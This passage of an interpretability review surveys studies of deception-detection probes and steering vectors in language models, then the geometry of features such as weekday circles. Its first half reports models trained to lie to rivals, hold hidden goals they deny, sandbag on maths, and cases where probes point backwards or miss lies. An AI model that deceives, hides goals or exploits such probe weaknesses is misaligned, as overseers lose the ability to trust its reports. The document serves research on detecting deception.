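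The single-pair probes are the least reliable. The direction for "Are you a helpful AI?" is the activation at "no" minus the activation at "yes", so it includes everything that differs between those two words in that context. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this direction in 2024 in a study of models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour. For the "Are you being deceptive?" direction, the sign that scores better changes between tests. Reversing it would raise its first score from 0.196 to 0.804 but lower its second from 0.655 to 0.345.

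Inserting a true answer after a persona prompt also produces text the model would not have written, which could disrupt a probe however it was trained. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by inserting both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the persona prompt. Six of the other eight earlier probes in this comparison, which included a variant by von Klinski and colleagues, also improved. The failures therefore depend on whether the true or the false answer fits the prompt, not on unnatural text in general.

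### Reversing one correlation at a time

When a prompt instructs a model to play a persona, an answer that fits the prompt is more likely, agrees with the persona's beliefs, and complies with the instruction. For each of these properties, Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset in which the false answer has the property and the true answer lacks it.

To separate truth from likelihood, the prompt is a quiz in which false answers earn points. After many rounds of mostly false answers, the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer in every test pair. The quiz also states the correct answer in each round, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches that answer, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

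For persona belief, the system prompt introduces a character named Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the answer to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, therefore contradicts Nora's belief without violating any instruction.

To separate truth from compliance, the prompt asks a question such as "What is 7+6?" and requires the answer in square brackets. The true reply is "(13)", which uses the wrong kind of brackets, and the false reply is "[11]". Other examples require round brackets, so a probe can't succeed by recognising one kind of bracket. The earlier probes did worst on this test. In Llama, all of them scored below 0.4 except the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, whose sign was reversed.

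A wrong answer in the right brackets may also be more likely than a correct answer in the wrong ones, so the compliance test does not entirely separate compliance from likelihood. But likelihood alone can't explain the results. The probe trained on statements in a chat and the "Did you lie?" probe both score 1.000 when truth opposes likelihood, but 0.105 and 0.141, respectively, when truth opposes compliance.

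### Training on answers that disobey

The new probe in the table was trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Two thirds of its training data have the usual form, in which the user asks for a fact and the reply is a true or false statement, either affirmative or negated. In the remaining third, the system prompt is an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the instruction is "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as true. In these examples the false reply follows the instruction, and the model gives it more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability.

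But when the user asks for a fact, a true statement complies with the request and a false one doesn't. Compliance therefore agrees with truth in two thirds of the training data and disagrees in one third, a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The difference of means would still partly reflect compliance, but a logistic regression can learn to ignore it because the data include every combination of truth and compliance.

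Perfect scores against likelihood and compliance were to be expected, since the training data already separated truth from both. Von Klinski and colleagues say the same about all three tests. The result for persona belief is slightly more informative because the training data contain no characters with beliefs of their own. On that test in Gemma 3, the probe trained only on statements in a chat scored 0.000, and the new probe scored 0.999.

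The persona results are better evidence, since neither the personas nor their topics occur in the training data. When both answers had the same persona prompt, adding disobedient answers to the training data raised the AUROC in Llama from 0.885 to about 0.975, whether or not that data also included the chemical elements. In Gemma 4, the new probe scored 0.988, while the probe trained without disobedient answers scored 0.215. But the new probe scored lowest on a fictional persona in every model, and in Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 on a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model's facts about such detailed fictional worlds may be entangled with its facts about the real one.

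The three confounds do not fully explain why earlier probes failed on personas. In Llama, the DolusChat probe has the lowest score on the compliance test, 0.032, but the highest score of the earlier probes under a shared persona prompt. In Gemma 4, by contrast, the "Did you lie?" probe scores 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confound tests and 1.000 on the original persona data, but only 0.171 when both answers follow the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

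The follow-up question may be responsible. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round has lied by a flat-earther's standards, so the probe could be giving the right answer for the persona. Nora's belief might not have this effect because the prompt explicitly allows the reply to depart from it. If this explanation is correct, the probe failed because its question meant something different within the role, and no dataset about brackets or probabilities would have revealed this.

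### Why a truth probe can point backwards

Jayabahu shows that a probe can score far below 0.5 because of perfect aliasing, in which two labels agree on every training example. Such a score could also suggest that a deceptive model has learned to hide the truth. His experiments use a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be the model's ally or rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

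Suppose we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. We could label each example with either the true bit or the answer that the game prescribes. These are identical with an ally, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe would have the same training data and the same weights. Which label the probe predicts matters only with a rival, where the two are always opposite.

On the rival trials, the AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1, because switching labels swaps the two groups that the AUROC compares. Every correctly ranked pair becomes a wrongly ranked one and vice versa, while ties count as half either way. A probe that scores 0.006 for truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer on the same activations.

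A linear model shows when the probe will point backwards. Let y be the true bit and z the prescribed answer, both written as +1 or −1, and let the activation contain yt + za. With allies z = y, so the difference of means lies along t + a. With rivals z = −y, so the activation contains y(t − a), and projecting it onto the probe gives

y(t + a)·(t − a) = y(|t|² − |a|²).

The probe ranks rival trials correctly if the true bit has the larger effect on the activations, and in reverse if the prescribed answer does. The same algebra applies to affirmative and negated city statements, a parallel Jayabahu also draws. If the prescribed answer's effect grows as the model prepares its output, this may explain why the probes usually classify the true bit correctly in middle layers and reverse it only in later ones.

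Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials averaged a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. In four other reward-trained models that lied to rivals almost every time, probes trained only on ally trials scored between 0.000 and 0.056, while those trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

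Reversal did not occur in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models. This fits the formula, since a model can always give rivals the same answer without computing the prescribed one.

The comparison between ally-only and mixed training shows that the true bit can be decoded from the final layer, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels, because mixed training used 700 examples and ally-only training about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of that bit rather than something the model worked out.

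To test for copying, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B with instructions to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay suggests the later layers contain the result of the comparison. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, so Jayabahu couldn't repeat the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model that hasn't been caught lying.

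### Refitting a probe or keeping it fixed

Researchers often compare prompts or stages of training by fitting a new probe to each. A difference in scores may then come from the activations or from the probes. Jayabahu tested this with 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the model's weights fixed. When he fitted a new truth probe to the ally trials for each version, the probes' AUROCs on trials with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. He then fitted a single probe to a fifteenth version and used it on the other 14, where its AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

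For the version with the largest disagreement, both probes classified held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy. With rivals, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Further validation on honest conversations could not have predicted this difference, because both probes already had perfect scores there.

Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes, because a frozen probe tests whether an old direction still works, while refitting tests whether any direction does. In Gemma-2-9B, a frozen mixed-trained probe from the game with a stated bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, but a probe refitted to that task reached 1.000 by layer 24.

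### False alarms and changes of style

A lie detector also has to avoid flagging a model that says something false without deceiving anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play. Some test prompts asked for sarcasm or for "wrong answers only", or had the model speak as an alien or a medieval peasant. Others had it translate a deceptive line or recite it like an actor in rehearsal. Gupta and colleagues labelled all the responses as honest, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive. The failures on the recital and translation prompts are the clearest because the model makes no claim of its own in them.

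Kumar tested whether probes still work when the model has to answer in one of eight styles, such as slang, poetry or pirate talk. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average AUROC was 0.485, which is no better than chance. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data, and the new probe reached 0.983 on the other four. However, the two experiments used different layers. At the second experiment's layer, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the four test styles, so the more varied training data raised the AUROC by only 0.062. Most of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 must have another cause, and Kumar attributes the difference between the two baselines to the layer.

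More varied training did improve the probe, raising its score on sarcasm, the hardest of the four test styles, from 0.793 to 0.932. But the labels still come from the instruction, and Kumar acknowledges that the probe may only have become better at recognising deceptive prompts in any style.

### What counts as true when a model plays a role

Gupta and colleagues count the medieval peasant's false statements as honest, because the role demands them and nobody intends to mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues count the medieval physician's false statements as lies. A probe that flags both personas would be wrong by the first standard and right by the second, so these studies disagree partly about what counts as a lie, rather than about how well probes work.

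Von Klinski and colleagues define truth as the model's default belief, which is the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They check for consistency by asking each question five times. They chose this definition for safety, because false medical advice can harm a reader whatever role the model was playing. The definition would also allow for false beliefs, since a model that repeats its own mistake isn't lying. But they discarded every question on which the assistant's answer disagreed with the facts, so default belief and factual truth always match in their data. The results therefore can't show which of the two the new probe detects.

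In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) aim to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence that the model believes something: the context clearly establishes it, the model states it once the pressure to lie is removed, or the model needed the belief to do well in training. A knowing falsehood in this sense can be true if the model is wrong about the facts.

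Their experiments suggest that such beliefs can depend on the role. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free-tier users. For enterprise customers, a probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the false ones at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the system prompt identified the user as free-tier, the probe caught only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might "believe" that it has no such goal. A developer who wants to know what the model will do for any customer would still count those denials as false.

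### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

The Bird Labs experiment belongs to a set of tests in which the words alone don't show whether the model is lying. Two models can deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, and the denial may be false for one and true for the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on examples in which the conversation or common knowledge does show whether the model is lying. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, with equal numbers of true and false final statements.

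Much of the dataset has a crossed design. After an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply is "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer, and "No" is false after an honest one. Neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself, so the probe has to combine them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for the length of the conversation. In the families that contained text the model had written, they included text it had not written, so that a probe could not use authorship to predict the label.

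In many tests they likewise add a question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". This removes any constant effect of the topic or persona. The Bird Labs result and the hidden-goal results below come from their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once and is not linear.

Hollinsworth and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3.6-27B to have a hidden goal and deny it, and used seven others from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about goals it did not have, which it honestly denied. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. It was only 0.63 for the eighth, which was trained to do badly at maths on purpose, but rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of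 the behaviour. They take this as a sign that the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees evidence.

Fine-tuning could also make a model react strongly to any mention of its own goal, whether or not it is lying. The Bird Labs model is evidence against this explanation. Its goal and weights were the same for both kinds of customer, but the probe flagged its denials only for enterprise customers.

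Another test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in all ten attempts. A hint then led it to choose a different answer, and the probes had to detect which answers went against its earlier choice. In Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters, the non-linear probe scored close to 1. These data may not completely separate belief from correctness, because if the model usually knows the right answer, the answers against its belief will usually be wrong.

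The third test used questions about Chinese politics, on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, including a linear probe that averages logistic regressions from several layers. Another language model labeled the answers by reading them, so the falsehoods are hidden only from a monitor that is censored in the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the answers that the labeling model rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which makes the test easier.

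These are the strongest results so far for detecting lies that a reader could miss, but the probes were not always better than asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that the model assigned to admitting it had been untruthful with the probability of denying it. This comparison, which requires access to the model's output probabilities but no probe, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight hidden-goal models, compared with 0.908 for the non-linear probe. A model's probabilities can therefore reveal a lie even when its most likely reply is another denial.

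### One probe for several kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, tokens and layers. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for 2.7%. They also tested probes on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard prompts and 0.721 with the best single pair. It rose to 0.797 when they chose the best pair for each dataset from 23 pairs that targeted particular kinds of deception or served as controls.

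They conclude that organisations should choose probes for the specific deception they worry about. However, they picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the test scores, so part of the improvement from 0.721 to 0.797 reflects luck. On a dataset of answers given under pressure to contradict known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, and a probe with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain information about the labels, but these scores don't show whether that information concerns deception or something else about each dataset.

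Kumar found that probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on instructed false answers scored 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs. A probe for an unrelated feature should score about 0.5, so the much lower score suggests that the two datasets share some property whose relation to the label is reversed between them, as with the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game. Kumar instead interprets such failures as evidence that different kinds of deception have separate representations.

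Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction because the first principal component of the activations reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But the direction of greatest variance isn't necessarily the best one for detecting deception. On the same data, logistic regression, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998.

Probes transfer better between instructed and spontaneous deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had another language model judge which answers were deceptive. A probe trained on these answers scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The deception directions from the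 two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabricated information and 0.435 for omitted information.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, or that its noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features of the setting. A related explanation is perfect aliasing, which means the instructed probe can succeed in training by detecting the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous data. The spontaneous probe has to rely on some other feature, and it transfers when that feature also occurs in instructed lies. The study covers only one model, and the judge agreed with a human on 85% of ratings for fabrication and 82% for omission.

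A single probe may still be enough for a narrower target. Hollinsworth and colleagues used one training set to detect hidden goals, changed answers and political falsehoods, and on most of the larger models their linear probes detected hidden side tasks nearly as well as the more complex probes did. But Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for false statements, not misleading true ones, while Natarajan and colleagues' list of deceptions includes concealment and partial truths. Luikham's results also suggest that omissions are hard to detect. When a probe trained on instructed examples sorted spontaneous answers into honest answers, fabrications and omissions, it recognised 99.5% of the honest answers but only 39% of the omissions and 16% of the fabrications.

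## Checking whether one direction can capture the feature

Every method described so far returns a single direction, whatever shape the representation has. If a model stores a feature on a circle, these methods still return one vector, which may be useless even if the dataset is perfect. When a probe fails to transfer between datasets, as the deception probes did, the cause may therefore be how the model represents the feature rather than the data.

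### Four kinds of representation

| How the model codes the feature | Linear probe | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Along several axes of a flat subspace | Reads each axis separately | Mixes whichever changes the pairs contain |
| On a circle or another curve | Reads some labels and fails on others | Shrinks as the pairs cover more of a circle, and vanishes for a full turn |
| By magnitude | Has an AUROC of 0.5 if both signs are equally common | Vanishes if both signs are equally common |
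| Along a direction that depends on context | Works unless the directions cancel | May fit no context well |

The simplest case where one direction is not enough is a feature that occupies a flat subspace. Suppose a model represents a city's longitude along one axis and its latitude along another. Two linear probes can read the location exactly, and the equation z = Ac still holds, with two columns for location instead of one. The average displacement depends on the pairs. If the city moves one unit east in half of them and one unit north in the other half, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which points north-east, although the city doesn't move in that direction in any pair.

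*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation gives it coordinates that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if it splits into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other (their squares add up to a constant). The paper considers a circle non-linear only because it needs more than one dimension. It still lies in a plane, so linear probes can read both coordinates.

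### Seven days on a circle

Let the activation for day k be

hₖ = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

with k = 0 for Monday and k = 6 for Sunday. The displacement for "one day later" is hₖ₊₁ − hₖ. It always has the same length, 0.87, but each displacement points 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees further round than the last. The Monday-to-Tuesday displacement therefore has a cosine of 0.62 with the next one, −0.22 with the one after that, and −0.90 with the one after that. Added together, the seven displacements lead back to Monday:

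(h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (h₀ − h₆) = 0.

The direction for "one day later" averages to zero over all seven pairs of consecutive days, even though the model represents every day perfectly. Averaging only some of the pairs gives a non-zero vector, but it won't work for all days. For example, adding the Monday-to-Tuesday displacement to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday, which is one day earlier instead of one day later.

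Whether a linear probe works depends on the label. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest, so probes for weekends and for Wednesdays are both perfect, but no straight line in this plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday and Thursday. A linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, explains only 66% of the variance because Sunday lies next to Monday. But two linear probes trained to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle recover the day exactly.

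Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without looking for weekdays in particular. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, then scored each group on how hard it was to break down into lower-dimensional features. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. The other high-ranking groups may represent something nobody has recognised, or most features may be one-dimensional.

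To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday and 143 month questions correctly. The researchers then replaced the model's position on the circle with another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't imply that a model can calculate with it. According to later work by Feucht and others, Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition, so it's uncertain what role the circle plays in the calculation.

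### A ring or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues tested whether the positions between the seven days on the circle mean anything, which the seven points alone can't establish. They used phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, as they would if the circle represented continuous time.

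Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step along the part of the early–late displacement that lies outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Time of day thus has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays.

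When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed in layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. The same movement in layer 28 changed the output more smoothly, as Wurgaft and others had reported earlier. Gupta and colleagues think this is because layer 28 is close to the output, so the remaining layers have little opportunity to amplify or suppress differences. Part of the step pattern in layer 2 comes from the scores for the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained after they excluded those scores. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. The evidence still favours seven separate states, so a smooth curve fitted through them may include points that have no meaning.

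Gupta and colleagues' test on ordinary web text matters more for contrast pairs. The activations for any one weekday varied widely between excerpts, typically lying 0.65 times the ring's radius from their average. When they swapped the other six weekdays into each excerpt and subtracted the mean of the seven versions, that distance fell to 0.23 times the radius. Context mostly shifts all seven days together without rotating the ring, so the displacement from Monday to Tuesday is much the same in different sentences. Matched pairs therefore work well for any two particular days, even though no single direction represents "later".

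### Coding by magnitude

Suppose the activation x along one axis is −2 and 2 for two examples with the feature, and −1 and 1 for two without it. A linear probe on x can only rank the four examples by x or by −x. Ranked by x, 2 comes above both −1 and 1, while −2 comes below both, so two of the four comparisons between the classes are right and the AUROC is 0.5. Ranking by −x gives the same result. But x² is 4 for both examples with the feature and 1 for both without it, so it separates the classes perfectly.

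A cut-off at 1.5 classifies three of the four examples correctly, so a researcher who reports only the best accuracy, 75%, might mistake the feature for a weakly linear one. The difference of means is zero because both classes have a mean of zero. If we pair 2 with 1 and −2 with −1, the displacements are +1 and −1, which also average to zero. Their top principal component still lies along the axis because it doesn't depend on their signs. The sign of the activation can also encode an unrelated feature, which a probe could classify perfectly on the same axis.

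Magnitude coding does occur in trained networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single vector, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 entries, represented the token at each position by magnitude. The researchers had first expected each token to have its own linear subspace, and then each pair of neighbouring tokens. They compare the representation they found to an onion, with a layer for each position. Any direction cuts through several layers, so a linear probe cannot read one position alone. Similarly, the number 352 encodes three digits at different scales, and no linear function of the number returns the middle digit.

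GRUs with 128, 512 or 1,024 hidden-state entries learned position-specific linear subspaces, although Csordás and colleagues found these compatible with onion-like mechanisms too. This suggests that networks use magnitude when they have too few dimensions for separate subspaces. Language models have thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so the sizes at which GRUs switch are weak evidence of where a transformer would.

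The model's confidence about the day is a milder case, found in the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly a prompt favoured one of two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the prompt became less certain, the activation moved inwards along the line for one of the days, without moving around the ring towards the other. When both days were equally likely, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain. In this plane, the angle represents the day and the distance from the centre represents confidence. A single linear probe for confidence across all seven days would fail in this plane, because the certain and uncertain activations are both centred on zero. Another part of the activation could still represent confidence linearly.

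### Directions that depend on context

A model may also represent a feature linearly within each context but use a different direction in each one. Suppose there are four contexts, and truth moves the activation by 1 along a different axis in each, with all four axes perpendicular to one another. The average displacement is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has length ½ and a cosine of 0.5 with the correct direction in every context. Steering with it moves the activation only a quarter of the required distance along the relevant axis, and the same amount along the other three.

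A probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) still gives 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, as long as nothing else varies along these axes. This probe points in the same direction as the average displacement, so a direction can classify perfectly in all contexts and steer poorly in each. If the feature has opposite directions in two contexts, both methods fail. The average displacement is zero when the contexts are equally common, and no linear probe can do better than chance on that axis.

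### Othello and the wrong label

The Othello experiments mentioned earlier show how a poor choice of label can create the appearance of opposite directions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) needed a non-linear probe to read the colours of the pieces reliably. Their interventions showed that the representation affects which moves the model predicts. For a while, the board looked like a prominent example of a non-linear feature that a model uses.

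In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) replaced the colour labels with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes could then read the board, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to control the model.

The difference arises because colour is the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if a piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The colour is then c = ms, with +1 for black. If the activation contains mt, for some direction t, a black piece adds t on black's turns and −t on white's. These contributions cancel on average, so no linear probe can read the colour from this part of the activation, even though the model represents ownership linearly.

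The linear colour probes probably reached 62–75% accuracy by recognising empty squares. On a half-empty board, a probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every piece classifies 50% + 25% = 75% of squares correctly. Researchers could easily mistake this partial success for a weak or noisy linear representation.

A researcher can check for this problem by splitting the data on a variable that might reverse the label and fitting a linear probe to each part. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a colour probe would work. A separate colour probe would work on white's turns, with nearly opposite weights. Thinking of the right variable is difficult. Whose turn it is seems obvious in hindsight, but nobody has a list of the variables that could reverse "deceptive" or "harmful".

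Later studies support the finding that models trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learn the board layout. But a model may not use a linear representation it has learned. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model that makes legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from its activations, but changing that representation did not affect its moves the way it did in deeper models.

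### When the probe does the work

If a linear probe fails, the natural next step is to try a more flexible one, such as a small neural network. In the Othello example, such a probe could read m and s separately and multiply them, so it would report the colour accurately even if the model never computed it. High accuracy from a flexible probe therefore shows only that the activations contain enough information to determine the label. Early layers of a language model often preserve most of the text, so a large enough probe could work out almost anything a reader could.

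The selectivity test with random labels helps limit this problem. So does training the same probe on an untrained network or on the model's input vectors. If the probe performs equally well there, its performance doesn't depend on anything the trained layers added.

Designing a probe to test one hypothesis is often more informative than adding hidden units. For example, a researcher can test for magnitude coding by adding squares and products of the activation's entries to a linear probe. An activation with 4,096 entries has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, such terms, and a probe with that many could fit almost any dataset. Using eight principal components instead reduces the number to 36. But the feature may lie outside those components, so a negative result is weak evidence.

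Even linear probes can be too flexible when a feature has few values. To find the weekday circle for their interventions, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of each day's angle from the top five principal components. If the averages for the seven days were all equally far apart, with no circular order, they would span six dimensions. A probe using a random five of those dimensions could still fit, on average, five sixths of the variance of any arrangement of the days on a circle. A good fit in five dimensions is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the days in a circle.

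Fitting the same probe to scrambled orders of the days would be a suitable control. Seven days have 6!/2 = 360 possible circular orders, ignoring direction and starting point. Gupta and colleagues used a related test that needs no probe. They searched for the shortest closed route through the seven averages and found the calendar order for every ring they fitted. A random arrangement would give that order once in 360 cases. Engels and colleagues also found the circle in the top two components at many layers, where the probe has much less freedom.

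### What predicts unreliable steering

With a feature such as sycophancy, nobody knows in advance whether to look for a circle or a dependence on context, but the displacements themselves may suggest that one direction is not enough. In his thesis on steering, Braun tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 other prompts to test it. Depending on the format of the training prompts, steering moved 29–43% of the test prompts in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

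Two measurements predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. The first was the average cosine between each pair's displacement and the mean displacement. The second was how well the two classes separate along the mean displacement, measured by

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class along that direction. Higher values of either went with larger effects and fewer prompts moving the wrong way.

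Braun also found that individual displacements were about twice as long as their mean for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all displacements are equally long, their average cosine with the mean is the inverse of this ratio, so it would be about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest. Even for the easiest behaviours, a typical displacement would be about 60 degrees away from the mean.

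Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. His data fit this explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. With a ratio of 4, the part of each displacement that differs from the mean is √(4² − 1) = 3.9 times as long as the mean. Unrelated changes of random sign, such as differences in topic, would produce the same figure even in a perfectly linear model. Tan and others had earlier attributed much of the variation between prompts to which answer token stood for the desired behaviour, a confound in the test format.

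Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with instructions or examples of the behaviour, but none solved the problem. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. He takes this as evidence that the cause lies in the model's representation. However, all seven formats used the same underlying questions, so they could share the same unintended changes.

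He also found that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis separated the two classes with little overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This isn't evidence for linear representations, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit the classifiers, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling of that many points. His findings are also correlations from a single model, as he acknowledges.

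*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains unreliable steering while still assuming that concepts are represented as linear directions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Adding a vector for one concept then also changes others, and these changes can help or hinder the intended effect depending on the prompt. In this theory, each prompt has its own central axis, which runs from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept. Two steering vectors at the same angle to this axis can have opposite effects because they deviate from it in different directions.

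Gao and colleagues prove that the displacement is enough to tell how large the deviation is but not whether it will help, since different combinations of concepts can produce the same displacement. They also point out that, according to Bas and Novak, measures of separability such as Braun's don't consistently predict steering success. They tested their account on 100 concepts in several models. But because the axis and the helpful directions differ for every prompt, the theory is compatible with a wide range of outcomes and is hard to refute with steering results alone. The theory does show that erratic steering is not in itself evidence of a curved or context-dependent representation.

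### How far a straight line will do

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. The table shows how quickly a straight-line approximation to a circle becomes less accurate as two points on it move farther apart. It compares the arc between the points with the straight line between them, and gives the distance from the line's midpoint to the circle.

| Angle between the points | Length of the arc divided by the straight line | Distance of the midpoint from the circle, in radii |
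|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.005 | 0.02 |
| 51° (neighbouring weekdays) | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 90° | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| 180° | 1.57 | 1.00 |

Hardly any experiment would detect the curvature of a 20-degree arc. If the arc spans 180 degrees, the midpoint between its two ends is the centre of the circle, where the activation indicates no value more than any other.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Shape of Beliefs* that linear methods worked locally but failed globally in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean varied, the activations followed a smooth curve.

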